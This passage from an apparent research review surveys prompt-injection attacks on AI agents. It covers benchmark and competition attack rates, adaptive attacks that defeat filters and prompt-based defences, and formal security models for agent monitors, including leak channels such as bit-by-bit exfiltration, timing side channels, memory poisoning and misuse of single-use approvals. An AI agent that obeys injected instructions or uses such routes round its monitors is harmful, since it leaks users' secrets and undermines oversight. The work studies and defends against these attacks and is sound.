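AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations of tasks and goals (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026), but its standard attack rarely works on newer models. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), that attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a defence that did nothing would score almost perfectly in such a test.

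Attack success can also be zero because the agent did very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) recorded no successful attacks on Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but in the logs the agent often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers then instructed it to assume that it had enough information to act, so that caution about missing details would not be counted as resistance to attack. Some AgentDojo cases are themselves faulty. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the attacker's text overwrites the bill that the user wants to pay. No agent can complete that task, whatever its defence, so such cases make a defence look more damaging to the agent's usefulness than it is.

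### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Debenedetti and colleagues intended AgentDojo to be extended with new attacks. They argued that it is extremely easy to build a defence against any specific attack, so a serious evaluation needs adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or revises to defeat the defence being tested. Many developers nevertheless tested their defences only against the attacks that came with the benchmark.

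Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, first with AgentDojo's standard attack and then with an automated attacker that revised its text over six rounds. The attacker knew neither the model nor the defence and learned only how often each version worked. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped every standard attack, but the adaptive attacker's success rate was 28.0%.

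The rate also depended on how the user worded the request. Adaptive attacks got past PIGuard and succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to outside content, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. An average over both kinds of task would understate the risk for a company whose staff mostly make vague requests. With PIGuard, agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, depending on the model. Several defences that restrict the agent's actions instead of trying to recognise malicious text held up better.

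*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against stronger attacks, each adapted to the defence. In the original evaluations, attack success rates had been near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences only change the prompt: spotlighting marks text by its source, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these two as rarely as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases,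 while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Some of the twelve defences do not concern agents and are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model misbehave. Nasr and colleagues also followed each defence's original test procedure, so their success rates cannot be used to rank the defences. A developer could object that the attackers had far more computing power than an ordinary criminal would use on one mailbox. The researchers gave them that power deliberately, because they were asking whether a defence can be broken, not how much computing power it takes. That amount may matter a good deal to a company deciding how to protect its staff.

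An attack success rate means little without a description of the attacker. The filter PIGuard let through none of the standard attacks, 28% when the attacker learned only which attacks had succeeded, and 71% in the experiments of Nasr and colleagues, where the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score. The comparison is rough because the experiments did not all use the same set-up.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Anderson's panel reached much the same view of its tiger teams in 1972. Such a failure is stronger evidence for the defence when the testers tried harder to break it.

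### Public competitions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a three-week competition that used a $40,000 prize pool to motivate testers. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final answer, which is often all that a user reads, showed no sign of that action. Participants made 271,588 different attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

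These percentages depend on the definition of an attempt. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and revise the text before submitting it for judging. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts, but in 12.8% of the 67,634 entries that participants submitted. Opus 4.5 withstood 99.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

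Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the attack success rate against agents that work through text-based tools. The interval is so narrow that they seem to have treated the attempts as independent. But a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results, and people reused attacks that worked. One participant's group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. With different participants, the rate might easily have fallen outside the interval.

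Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to a single round of attack, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to bring about. Real attackers rarely know as much, so the participants probably had an easier task. But that doesn't make their success rate an upper bound, since more skilled people with the same access might succeed more often. Successes also kept growing roughly in line with attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. The researchers themselves advise against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

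The ranking of the models is more reliable, because participants did not know which model they were attacking, most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and the order changed little during the competition. Afterwards the researchers repeated 2,679 successful attacks on every model that could process them. Opus 4.5 was again the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. The attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Someone who tests a strong model with attacks collected on weak ones will therefore underestimate what a determined attacker could do to it.

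*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier, larger competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers then selected a set of attacks for further tests. Within ten queries, these succeeded against most models on nearly all of the targeted behaviours.

### One model in eight architectures

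Competitions mostly compare models, but an agent also has a loop, a memory and permissions. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared eight agent frameworks, the programs that surround a model, all running the same older open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The agents worked on 91 research questions while 14 kinds of attack arrived gradually over the conversation. A run counted as a security break if the log showed that the agent had, for instance, used a tool without authorisation or adopted a goal from untrusted content.

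The mean break rate ranged from 29% for the framework LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. The researchers also switched off individual features in two of the agents. Removing long-term memory reduced breaks from two kinds of attack (false information in retrieved documents and interference with the agent's plan) by up to 35%. Since the model stayed the same, these results suggest that the surrounding program substantially affects security.

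The exact ranking is less reliable. Each framework's mean covers only the attacks that apply to it, so the means are not all based on the same attacks. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It classes all eight frameworks as exposed to direct prompt injection, which by its definition means that at least 30% of runs ended in a break, but its abstract gives a success rate below 20% for attacks centred on the prompt. The main comparison also used only one model, so the order might differ with a stronger one.

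### Attack rates in system cards

AI companies report some of their own tests in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks at its release. Attack success rates vary so widely between settings that a result from one can mislead readers about another. VentureBeat reported several rates from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, attacks never succeeded, even over 200 attempts. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

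Safeguards outside the model can matter more than the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that the rate for Claude Opus 4.8, the May 2026 model, fell from 31.5% to 0.5% once the safeguards were on. It also explains why companies' figures are hard to compare. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers only attacks the company already knew, on the model's connections to outside services, and reports a score in which higher is better.

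A shared benchmark allows a fairer comparison. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5, which used a Gray Swan benchmark. An attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark at 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* discusses a separate browser test, in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, this result would put an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share that are vulnerable, but people chose the scenarios, so even that bound is optimistic.

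Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test the company reports, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 followed in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it operated a graphical interface.

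Models are clearly getting harder to attack in these tests. We know less about how much safer their users are, because the company that sells a model also decides which tests to publish, and attackers can study the released product for months.

### The case for measurement

Experiments have nevertheless proved people wrong, which no rating could do. The developers of the twelve defences had evidence that their defences worked, and many readers had no reason to doubt it. Nasr and colleagues overturned that evidence with successful attacks and success criteria that others could check, without needing a theory of language models.

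Measurement is also useful for comparing versions. Anthropic ran the same automated attacker against several models in its browser extension, with about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each figure. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports a success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. With that many attempts, chance could explain the difference between 8.0% and 7.6%, but not the drop to 1.4%. Goel's ten runs would have been too few to distinguish any of these rates. The improvement holds only for that attacker, and safeguards tuned against one attacker for long enough may stop few others.

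An experiment can also test the agent that people actually use, whereas a proof covers only a model of it. Rehberger attacked the product itself. AgentDojo lacks this advantage because it simulates the bank and the mailbox, and the competition lost part of it because the organisers scripted the start of each conversation. A tester who attacked Alice's real assistant could discover that data leaks through images in her mail program, even if nobody had thought of images beforehand, but only by monitoring all traffic leaving her computer. A test that counts only calls to Fetch would miss this leak and record the attack as a failure.

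## Formal definitions of a secure agent

A proof can cover emails that no tester has thought of, but it requires an exact definition of what the agent does and what counts as a leak. Goel takes a first step by representing an agent as a tuple (*M*, *T*, *E*, *P*) of its model, tools, environment and authority. In this informal account, risk arises when *P* exceeds what the task requires and spreads through tool calls.

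This tuple only lists an agent's parts, which is not enough to state a security theorem. Suppose two assistants start with the same model, tools, environment and authority. One gives up its right to send messages before it opens a stranger's email, and the other gives it up a few steps after opening the email. The stranger can steal data only from the second, but both have the same tuple because it does not include the agent's steps. The tuple also does not specify what an attacker can do, who could learn a secret, or what property the agent must satisfy. Because it does not include the task, "the minimum that the task requires" is also undefined.

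### The email example in steps

Dongol supplies the missing steps with a trusted planner, which turns Alice's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads anything from outside. For the email summary, the plan has three commands: read the account number into memory, read the email from the inbox, and compute the summary. The plan already includes the work the language model is supposed to do, so the rest of the formal model only has to describe how the language model can deviate from the plan.

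At any moment, the agent's configuration consists of its position in the plan, its memory, the inputs still to come, and the language model's context, meaning the untrusted texts the model has read in the current session. Fixed rules determine the next configuration. A run is the resulting sequence of configurations.

The attacker writes the emails and chooses how the language model misbehaves by picking a parser and a schedule. The parser is a function that turns each text into either a tool call or nothing, and the call's arguments may use anything in the agent's memory. The schedule determines at which steps the language model follows text in its context, and which text it follows. The monitor has a state and a rule for allowing or denying each request. In the simplest version, the state is the set of tools the agent currently holds, and the monitor allows a call if the tool is in that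 set.

An attack on Alice's assistant then looks like this:

- Step 0: the account number enters the memory.
- Step 1: the agent asks for the email. The monitor allows the request, and the text enters the memory and the context.
- Step 2: the plan would now compute the summary, but the schedule makes the language model obey the email. The parser turns the email into a call to Fetch with the account number as its argument. The agent still holds Fetch, so the monitor allows the call, and the attacker sees the number.
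- Step 3: the injected call has not changed the agent's position in the plan, so the agent computes the summary as usual and Alice notices nothing.

### What a monitor can enforce

The simplest security properties concern one run at a time. Such a property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "The agent never calls Fetch after reading an email" is a safety property, because the call at step 2 violates it whatever happens later. "Alice eventually gets a summary" is not a safety property, because the summary may still arrive however long she has waited.

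Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor which watches a single run, and stops it before a violation, can enforce only safety properties. The monitor must decide based on the finite part of the run it has seen so far. If it rejects a run, it does so at some point in that run, and it would have stopped any other run that began the same way. The policy it enforces is therefore a safety property. Not every safety property can be enforced this way, because the monitor may be unable to see or stop the relevant events, such as Alice's mail program loading an image.

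A safety property that forbids any call to Fetch containing Alice's number is not enough to keep the number secret. The attacker could ask for the digits in reverse. Or the email could tell the agent to fetch page 7 of the attacker's website if the number ends in 7, page 8 if it ends in 8, and so on. A run in which the agent fetches page 7 looks exactly like a run of an assistant that always fetches page 7, so we can only recognise the leak by asking which page the agent would have fetched if the number had been different.

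Forbidding every call to Fetch after an email blocks this leak, but it also blocks many harmless requests. A monitor can thus protect a secret by enforcing a safety property stricter than the goal, provided someone proves that the property implies the goal.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined such a goal in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. For Alice's assistant, let *a* be the texts that the attacker sends, *s* the secrets, and Obs(*a*, *s*) everything that the attacker then observes. If the agent is deterministic, noninterference requires

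Obs(*a*, *s*₁) = Obs(*a*, *s*₂) for all *a*, *s*₁ and *s*₂.

Noninterference means that the attacker sees the same thing whatever the secrets are. The definition compares pairs of runs because a secret leaks only if a different secret would have produced a different observation. Refuting noninterference therefore requires logs of two runs. For example, the same email makes two copies of the assistant fetch different pages when their account numbers end in 7 and 8.

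Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so two runs can differ even if the secrets are the same. The equation would then fail for an agent that leaks nothing. The probabilistic form compares the chances of each observation *o* instead:

Pr[Obs(*a*, *s*₁) = *o*] = Pr[Obs(*a*, *s*₂) = *o*] for all *a*, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *o*.

Other definitions tolerate a small difference ε. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) gives one that keeps the user's instruction fixed and varies the attacker's text. It compares a hostile text with a harmless one that contains the same permitted information. For every efficient attacker, the probability of a chosen bad event, such as a forbidden tool call, may differ by at most ε between the two texts. An attacker can send many emails, so ε would have to be far below 1% for the definition to give Alice much protection.

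Dongol avoids probabilities by giving both runs the same random choices. If the language model's random choices depend on neither the secrets nor the monitor's answers, each possible outcome corresponds to a behaviour that the attacker could have chosen, so a theorem about every behaviour also covers the random model.

Noninterference forbids useful agents. For example, Alice may want her assistant to use her calendar to answer emailed meeting requests, whoever sends them. The attacker can then send a request and receive an answer that depends on her calendar. Noninterference forbids this even though Alice intended it.

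The classical remedy is declassification, in which a policy specifies which secrets the agent may release, such as the calendar in reply to a meeting request. Someone has to write this policy for every task, and translating what a user wants into exact rules is difficult. The policy also doesn't measure how much of a release a prompt injection caused. A stricter variant, robust declassification, forbids the attacker to influence what the agent releases. It rejects even the honest calendar assistant, because that assistant reads the attacker's email to decide whether to reply, unless the developer explicitly marks that decision as acceptable.

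### Relative security

Relative security uses the task itself as the release policy. The idea comes from research on speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions early based on a guess. Attacks such as Spectre exploit this to extract secrets. A program is relatively secure if it leaks nothing under speculative execution that it would not also leak when its instructions run in order.

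Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but has a language model that never obeys untrusted text. Two runs leak the pair of secrets (*s*₁, *s*₂) if the attacker takes the same actions in both, the secrets are *s*₁ in one and *s*₂ in the other, and the attacker observes something different. The agent is relatively secure if, for all *s*₁ and *s*₂,

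two runs of the agent leak (*s*₁, *s*₂) ⟹ two runs of the reference agent leak (*s*₁, *s*₂).

The reference runs must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the agent's runs, but the attacker may send the reference agent different emails. Suppose the calendar assistant obeys an email that is not a meeting request but contains the instruction "send your calendar". The reference agent would ignore this email, but it would send the calendar in reply to a genuine meeting request. The attacker therefore learns nothing from the injection that a genuine request would not have revealed, so the assistant satisfies the definition. If the assistant also holds a password reset code and an email makes it include the code in its reply, it violates the definition, because no email makes the reference agent send the code.

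We can then study what an agent discloses without considering prompt injection. If the reference agent discloses at most the calendar, so does a relatively secure agent. If the plan makes no calls, as in Alice's email summary, the reference agent shows the attacker nothing. A relatively secure version of her assistant therefore also satisfies noninterference, at least for an attacker who sees only messages.

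Relative security can miss a large leak because it allows different emails for each pair of secrets. Suppose a service tells anyone who emails it a guess whether the guess equals Alice's four-digit PIN, and an injection makes the agent send the whole PIN. The agent still counts as relatively secure because, for any two PINs, guessing one of them makes the reference agent distinguish the two. But an honest visitor might need thousands of guesses to learn the PIN, while the attacker needs one email. This agent is not secure under Dongol's stricter definition, uniform relative security, which fixes the reference agent's emails before anyone looks at the secrets.

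### The fence theorem

A fence is a monitor that takes tools away from the agent when it first reads untrusted text. The main theorem about fences says, in slightly simplified form:

*Suppose the monitor revokes a set R of tools at the first untrusted read, and no trusted input gives any of them back. Then the agent is relatively secure for every plan, every parser whose instructions call only tools in R, and every schedule.*

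In the model, each injected instruction leads to a single tool call, and the schedule may depend on the number of steps taken but not on the secrets. The attacker sees the contents and order, but not the timing, of calls to attacker-visible tools that are not blocked. The theorem covers finite runs, and extends to infinite ones if the language model does not keep obeying injected instructions forever.

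The proof matches every run of the agent with a run of the reference agent. Before the first untrusted read, the context is empty, so the language model has no instructions to follow and both agents behave identically. Afterwards, the monitor silently refuses every injected call. The reference agent waits during a refused call, and the two agents take matching steps the rest of the time. Both runs have the same secrets, emails and observations, so the agent leaks nothing more than the reference agent does. The proof does not depend on the plan's purpose, so one proof about the monitor covers every plan. It also establishes the uniform version of relative security.

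For Alice's assistant, *R* contains Fetch. The language model may still generate a call that would send her number at step 2, but the monitor blocks it.

Three further examples show how much the timing of a fence matters. They have the same tools, but in each the plan specifies when the monitor locks the Send tool. The first agent reads the email, then the secret, and then locks Send, so an injected message can leak the secret before the lock. The second locks Send after reading the email and before reading the secret, but it can still leak whatever was in its memory at the start. Only the third, which locks Send before reading the email, is secure for every parser and schedule.

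Returning tools to the agent also requires care. In one of the loops, the agent regains the Send tool each time a new report arrives from Alice, while an old email is still in the context. The language model then follows the instructions in that email and sends the report to the attacker. Clearing the context before returning the tool prevents this. An injection can also defeat a fence if it runs a whole program instead of a single call, because the program can overwrite a variable that the plan later sends.

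### Twenty-five verdicts

Dongol analyses 25 small agents. Ten are relatively secure and nine leak. For the other six, the answer depends on what the attacker sees or on a further assumption:

| Agent | Relatively secure if | Leaks if |
|---|---|---|
| User approves the exact message | Attacker sees only messages | Attacker also sees timing |
| Two language models with privacy tags | Refused requests stay hidden | Attacker sees refused requests |
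| Secret setting grants an internal tool | Refusals stay hidden | Attacker sees which tool the monitor refused |
| Injected program overwrites a variable | A sandbox discards the change | The change persists |
| Injected program reads one of two web pages | Attacker cannot see which page | Attacker runs the web server |
| Spotlighting marks untrusted text | Language model respects the marks | Language model ignores them |

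In the agent with two language models, one model plans and has the tools but never sees untrusted text, while the other reads that text and has no tools. Its privacy tags are modeled on those of CaMeL, an agent design by Debenedetti and other researchers. The tags make the agent secure only because the monitor refuses every reply computed from private notes, including legitimate ones. Another agent leaks information about the notes because its plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the second model's answer. Both digits are public, so they pass the tag check, but an injection can make that answer, and therefore the digit sent, depend on the notes.

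The ten secure verdicts vary in scope. One covers every attack in the model, another covers every injected use of the Send tool, and the other eight cover only the attack built into the example, although the theorems about fences extend two of these. For instance, an agent that may fetch only a newsletter's address is secure against two particular injections, but a third leaks one bit by telling the agent to fetch the newsletter if the secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. A real attacker could detect this leak by counting messages, but Dongol's definition for an attacker who sees only messages can miss it, because the definition compares runs only if the same number of messages reaches the attacker between one email and the next.

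Isabelle/HOL checked all the proofs, which total about 31,600 lines. Dongol generated them with the help of Claude Code, but this doesn't make them less reliable, because Isabelle checks each step regardless of who wrote it. Isabelle cannot check whether a definition captures what Alice means by a leak. People have to judge that, and they might disagree with the definition in cases like the message-counting example.

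Engineers can also turn a proof that an agent leaks into a test of a real agent, because each proof consists of two secrets, one set of attacker inputs, and the observation that tells the two runs apart.

### Two kinds of human approval

Goel rates human approval "high" for security. Dongol analyses two versions of human approval for an assistant that answers email in a loop. In each turn, the assistant reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the assistant sends it. Its memory also holds private data that the assistant never sends under the plan.

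In the first version, Alice's approval permits one use of the Send tool. An attacker emails a request for the private data. After Alice approves her reply, but before the plan sends it, the language model tries to send the private data to the attacker. The monitor finds a valid approval and allows it. That uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks Alice's reply. This version leaks to any attacker who can read the messages.

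In the second version, Alice approves the exact text. Suppose she has approved the reply "Tuesday", and the injected call tries to send the day of her medical appointment, which is private. If the appointment is on Thursday, the monitor blocks the injected call and the planned reply goes out. If it is on Tuesday, the injected message matches the approval and goes out at once, and the monitor blocks the planned reply because no approval is left. In both cases the attacker receives a single message that reads "Tuesday".

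An attacker who sees only messages therefore learns nothing about the appointment. Dongol proves this for every parser whose instructions use the Send tool, and for every schedule in which the language model does not obey forever. But the assistant sends the message one step earlier if the appointment is on Tuesday. An attacker who can time the assistant's steps learns whether the private data equals the reply, which the reference agent never reveals. Ordinary email is probably too slow and irregular to measure this difference, but a service that answers within milliseconds might expose it.

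Goel's table gives a single rating of "high" for both versions and both attackers, so a developer who relies on it could build the version that leaks to everyone. Dongol's model treats whatever Alice approves as trusted input, so it leaves out Goel's concern about reviewers who stop reading. Approving the exact text won't help Alice if she approves an attacker's message without reading it.

### Assumptions and exclusions

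The theorems apply to a real agent only if the software around the language model satisfies seven assumptions:

- Trusted execution: a trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the language model cannot skip or change its steps.
- Complete mediation: every tool call and every read of untrusted text has to pass the monitor, which handles requests one by one.
- Mediated reads: untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
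- Silent denials: a refused request has no effect that the attacker can see.
- Limited observation: the attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the effects of the agent's internal steps. Showing Alice a reply must not load an image from the attacker's server.
- Fresh sessions: a new session clears everything that the language model has kept from untrusted text.
- Trusted channels: the attacker cannot write to the sources of trusted input. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is not a trusted source.

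An engineer can check some of these assumptions by inspecting the harness. According to Dongol, AgentDojo's harness satisfies complete mediation and mediated reads because it checks and executes every call itself, while an agent with an unmonitored browser does not. Rehberger published an attack in 2024 that broke the assumption about fresh sessions. A web page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory, and later conversations loaded it. In Dongol's model of this attack, a fence works again once the monitor treats the stored memory as untrusted text.

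The exclusions matter even more for current products. Dongol's theorems do not cover agents whose model chooses every call, because such agents have no fixed plan and so no reference agent to compare them with. Codex is one example, since its model decides what to do next after each result. The theorems also exclude attacks that do damage without leaking anything, so an injection that deletes all of Alice's email would not count as a violation. Nor do they cover systems of several agents, mistakes by the planner, or tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

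The theorems also don't cover a language model if whether it obeys an instruction depends on a secret. This gap is significant because a real model with Alice's account number in its prompt could follow an instruction such as "if the number ends in 7, do the following".

### Properties that need a judge

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define security for the agents that Dongol leaves out. In their model, the language model picks each action after seeing the user's request, the history of actions and results, and a long-term memory. An action is secure if it satisfies four properties:

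- Task alignment: the user's request is permissible and the agent's actions so far serve it.
- Action alignment: the next action serves the request.
- Source authorisation: the instructions behind the action come from authenticated sources.
- Data isolation: information flows only where a table of permissions allows it.

These properties cover much more than secrecy. For example, an assistant that deletes Alice's email while summarising it violates action alignment. But the properties would be hard for a monitor to check. Action alignment requires interpreting whether an action serves a request, and Siu and colleagues suggest using a language model as the judge or approximating the judgment with formal rules. Source authorisation requires identifying the text that caused the action, which they call an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. For data isolation,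 looking up a permission is easy, but the monitor must first trace where the information came from, and the language model may have mixed several sources into one sentence.

A cautious monitor can avoid this last problem by assuming that everything the language model writes depends on everything it has read, much as the agent design FIDES does with its labels. It can then check data isolation without a human or a model as judge, though it will also block some harmless messages. Action alignment has no such shortcut, because a rule that limits which tools the agent may use can't determine whether a particular use serves the request.

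The combined formula is also flawed because source authorisation never changes its verdict, although Siu and colleagues say that each property is necessary. The formula requires action alignment, and separately requires either that every source of instructions be authenticated or that the action satisfy action alignment. Any action that meets the first condition therefore meets the second. In one of Siu and colleagues' examples, a recipe website tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's request, but the formula accepts it unless data isolation fails. Trying to prove the necessity claim in a tool like Isabelle would have exposed the mistake.

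Alpay and Alpay choose properties that a simple program can check, and test them in three games. In the first, an agent summarises a document containing a planted instruction to output a certain marker. In the second, the agent answers a question about one customer while its context also includes another customer's record containing a secret marker. In the third, a tool's output tells the agent to use a forbidden tool. The attacker wins if the marker or the name of the forbidden action appears in the agent's response. The program can find these exact strings without a judge, but it misses a secret that the agent paraphrases, so finding no violations does not establish noninterference.

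The benchmark also records whether the marker was still in the prompt after the defence had processed it. In a small test with two Qwen3 models, attacks succeeded in 18 of 48 cases without a defence, in 21 of 48 when delimiters only labelled the untrusted text, and in none when a combination of defences removed all the markers. The difference between 18 and 21 could easily be chance. The zero result is better supported, because a model is very unlikely to guess a marker it has never seen. But the evaluators knew which strings to remove, and a real filter would not know every form that a secret or a malicious instruction can take.

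### A checklist for guarantees

Goel's tuple provides part of the first item that a guarantee for an agent must state. The complete list is longer:

1. System model: the steps the agent can take, their order, and who chooses them.
2. Attacker: what the attacker can write and control, and which behaviours of the language model the claim covers.
3. Observer: whether the attacker sees only the contents of messages, or also their number and timing, refused requests and visits to web pages.
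4. Property: the exact condition on runs or pairs of runs, including which disclosures are acceptable.
5. Enforcement: the component that prevents violations, and the point in the run at which it acts.
6. Assumptions: everything that the proof takes for granted about the rest of the system, in a form that an engineer can check.
7. Link to the running code: evidence that the product behaves like the model. Dongol's theorems concern models of agents, so a company that relied on them would have to supply this evidence itself.
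8. Behaviour under composition: whether the property survives a change of tools or the addition of another agent. Alice's unfenced assistant is relatively secure with only the inbox tool and with only Fetch, but leaks with both. Removing a tool can also turn a secure verdict into an insecure one, if the reference agent needed that tool for a disclosure that matched the injected one.
9. Task completion: a separate check that the agent still does its job. A monitor that refuses every call makes any agent relatively secure, because the reference agent can't do anything either.

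## Agent designs with security proofs

The fence that protects Alice's account number also blocks requests that contain no secrets and that no attacker has influenced. Information-flow control is more selective. It labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and uses the labels to decide whether to allow each tool call. Most agent designs that have a security proof, or aim for one, use some form of it.

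### Labels and the check at each tool call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. In its simplest version, FIDES labels each piece of data as either public or secret, and as either trusted or untrusted. Alice's request is public and trusted, her account number is secret and trusted, and a stranger's email is public and untrusted.

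When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label on each scale, an operation called a join. A text that draws on both the account number and the email is therefore secret and untrusted. Labels can also name people. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. For possible authors, the join instead combines the two lists, so if each of those groups could have written its document, any of the four people may have influenced the text.

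Before each tool call, the monitor applies two rules:

- A call with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if trusted data alone led to the call and its arguments.
- Data may go to a recipient only if the label allows that recipient to read it.

The injected call to Fetch breaks the first rule because it follows from a stranger's email, and the second because it contains a secret. The second rule alone would limit what an injection could make the agent send, but the injection could still make it send things. The first rule alone would allow a secret to leave whenever only trusted text had led to the call. Costa and colleagues treat such a release as intentional.

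The monitor doesn't have to recognise an attack, so rewording an attack doesn't help the attacker. But somebody has to label every tool's output correctly. If a developer labels web pages as trusted, an attacker can satisfy the first rule by writing a web page.

### Label explosion

In ordinary software, we can often tell which inputs affected a result, but a language model computes each token from the whole prompt, so any input token may influence any output token. A cautious system must therefore give the model's output every label in the prompt. The agent then appends this output to the prompt, and the labels accumulate, a problem called label explosion. For example, the system treats every later request as untrusted once the agent has read a stranger's email, and every later message as secret once it has read the account number.

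Costa and colleagues measured the effect on a basic agent with OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Adding label tracking and checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed from 84% to 42%, averaged over the four simulated environments, and from 93% to 20% in the Slack environment.

FIDES reduces label explosion by keeping data out of the prompt. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Suppose Alice asks the agent to send her three latest emails to Bob on Slack. The model can request a message to Bob with the variable as its content, and FIDES inserts the emails when it makes the call. Because the model has never read the emails, its decision to send and its choice of recipient remain trusted. The policy can then allow untrusted text in the message body.

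To summarise the emails, a model must read them. FIDES uses a second, quarantined model for this, which has no tools, and stores its answer in another variable. The software developer Simon Willison had proposed this division of labour as the dual-LLM pattern. An injected instruction can still spoil the summary, but it cannot send the summary to another recipient.

Sometimes the main model must learn something from the emails before it can decide what to do. For example, Alice may ask it to add a meeting to her calendar if anyone has requested one. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, and the policy can accept such an answer even though it comes from untrusted text. The attacker then controls one bit, which is probably too little to carry an injected instruction. But twenty such answers in one task would let an attacker choose among about a million combinations.

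Costa and colleagues also mention a method by Siddiqui and other researchers that identifies which messages influenced the model's response and regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response needs only the labels of those messages. FIDES does not use this method.

### Rules about sequences of actions

In an earlier design, published in 2024 by Balunović and other researchers at Invariant Labs, an analyser checks an agent's trace (its record of messages and tool calls) against rules written by a developer. A rule might forbid the agent from sending email after reading a web page. The analyser can enforce such a safety property if it checks every call before the call takes effect, but the guarantee covers only what the rules describe.

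Costa and colleagues note that a label-tracking monitor could also check rules of this kind if it recorded the agent's past actions. They conclude that such a monitor can enforce a combination of safety properties and explicit secrecy.

Explicit secrecy is weaker than noninterference. A run satisfies it if the steps the agent actually performed would have the same public effects when only the secrets are changed. This rules out copying an account number into a web address, but it still allows leaks through the agent's choices, such as visiting a harmless public page only when the number ends in 7. Costa and colleagues chose this property because noninterference would rule out almost any publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret. They argue that explicit secrecy is enough to stop most practical injections.

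The attacker in the FIDES proof can alter data from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls, but not their timing or the length of network packets. The proof also assumes that the labels are correct and that the language model always gives the same response to the same prompt. It covers a mathematical description of the agent's loop, not the FIDES software.

No attack in AgentDojo succeeded against FIDES when its checks were on. The benchmark's program counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was a real violation. With the checks off, hiding data reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 against the basic agent to 21. Those 21 succeeded because the model could still open variables that contained an attack.

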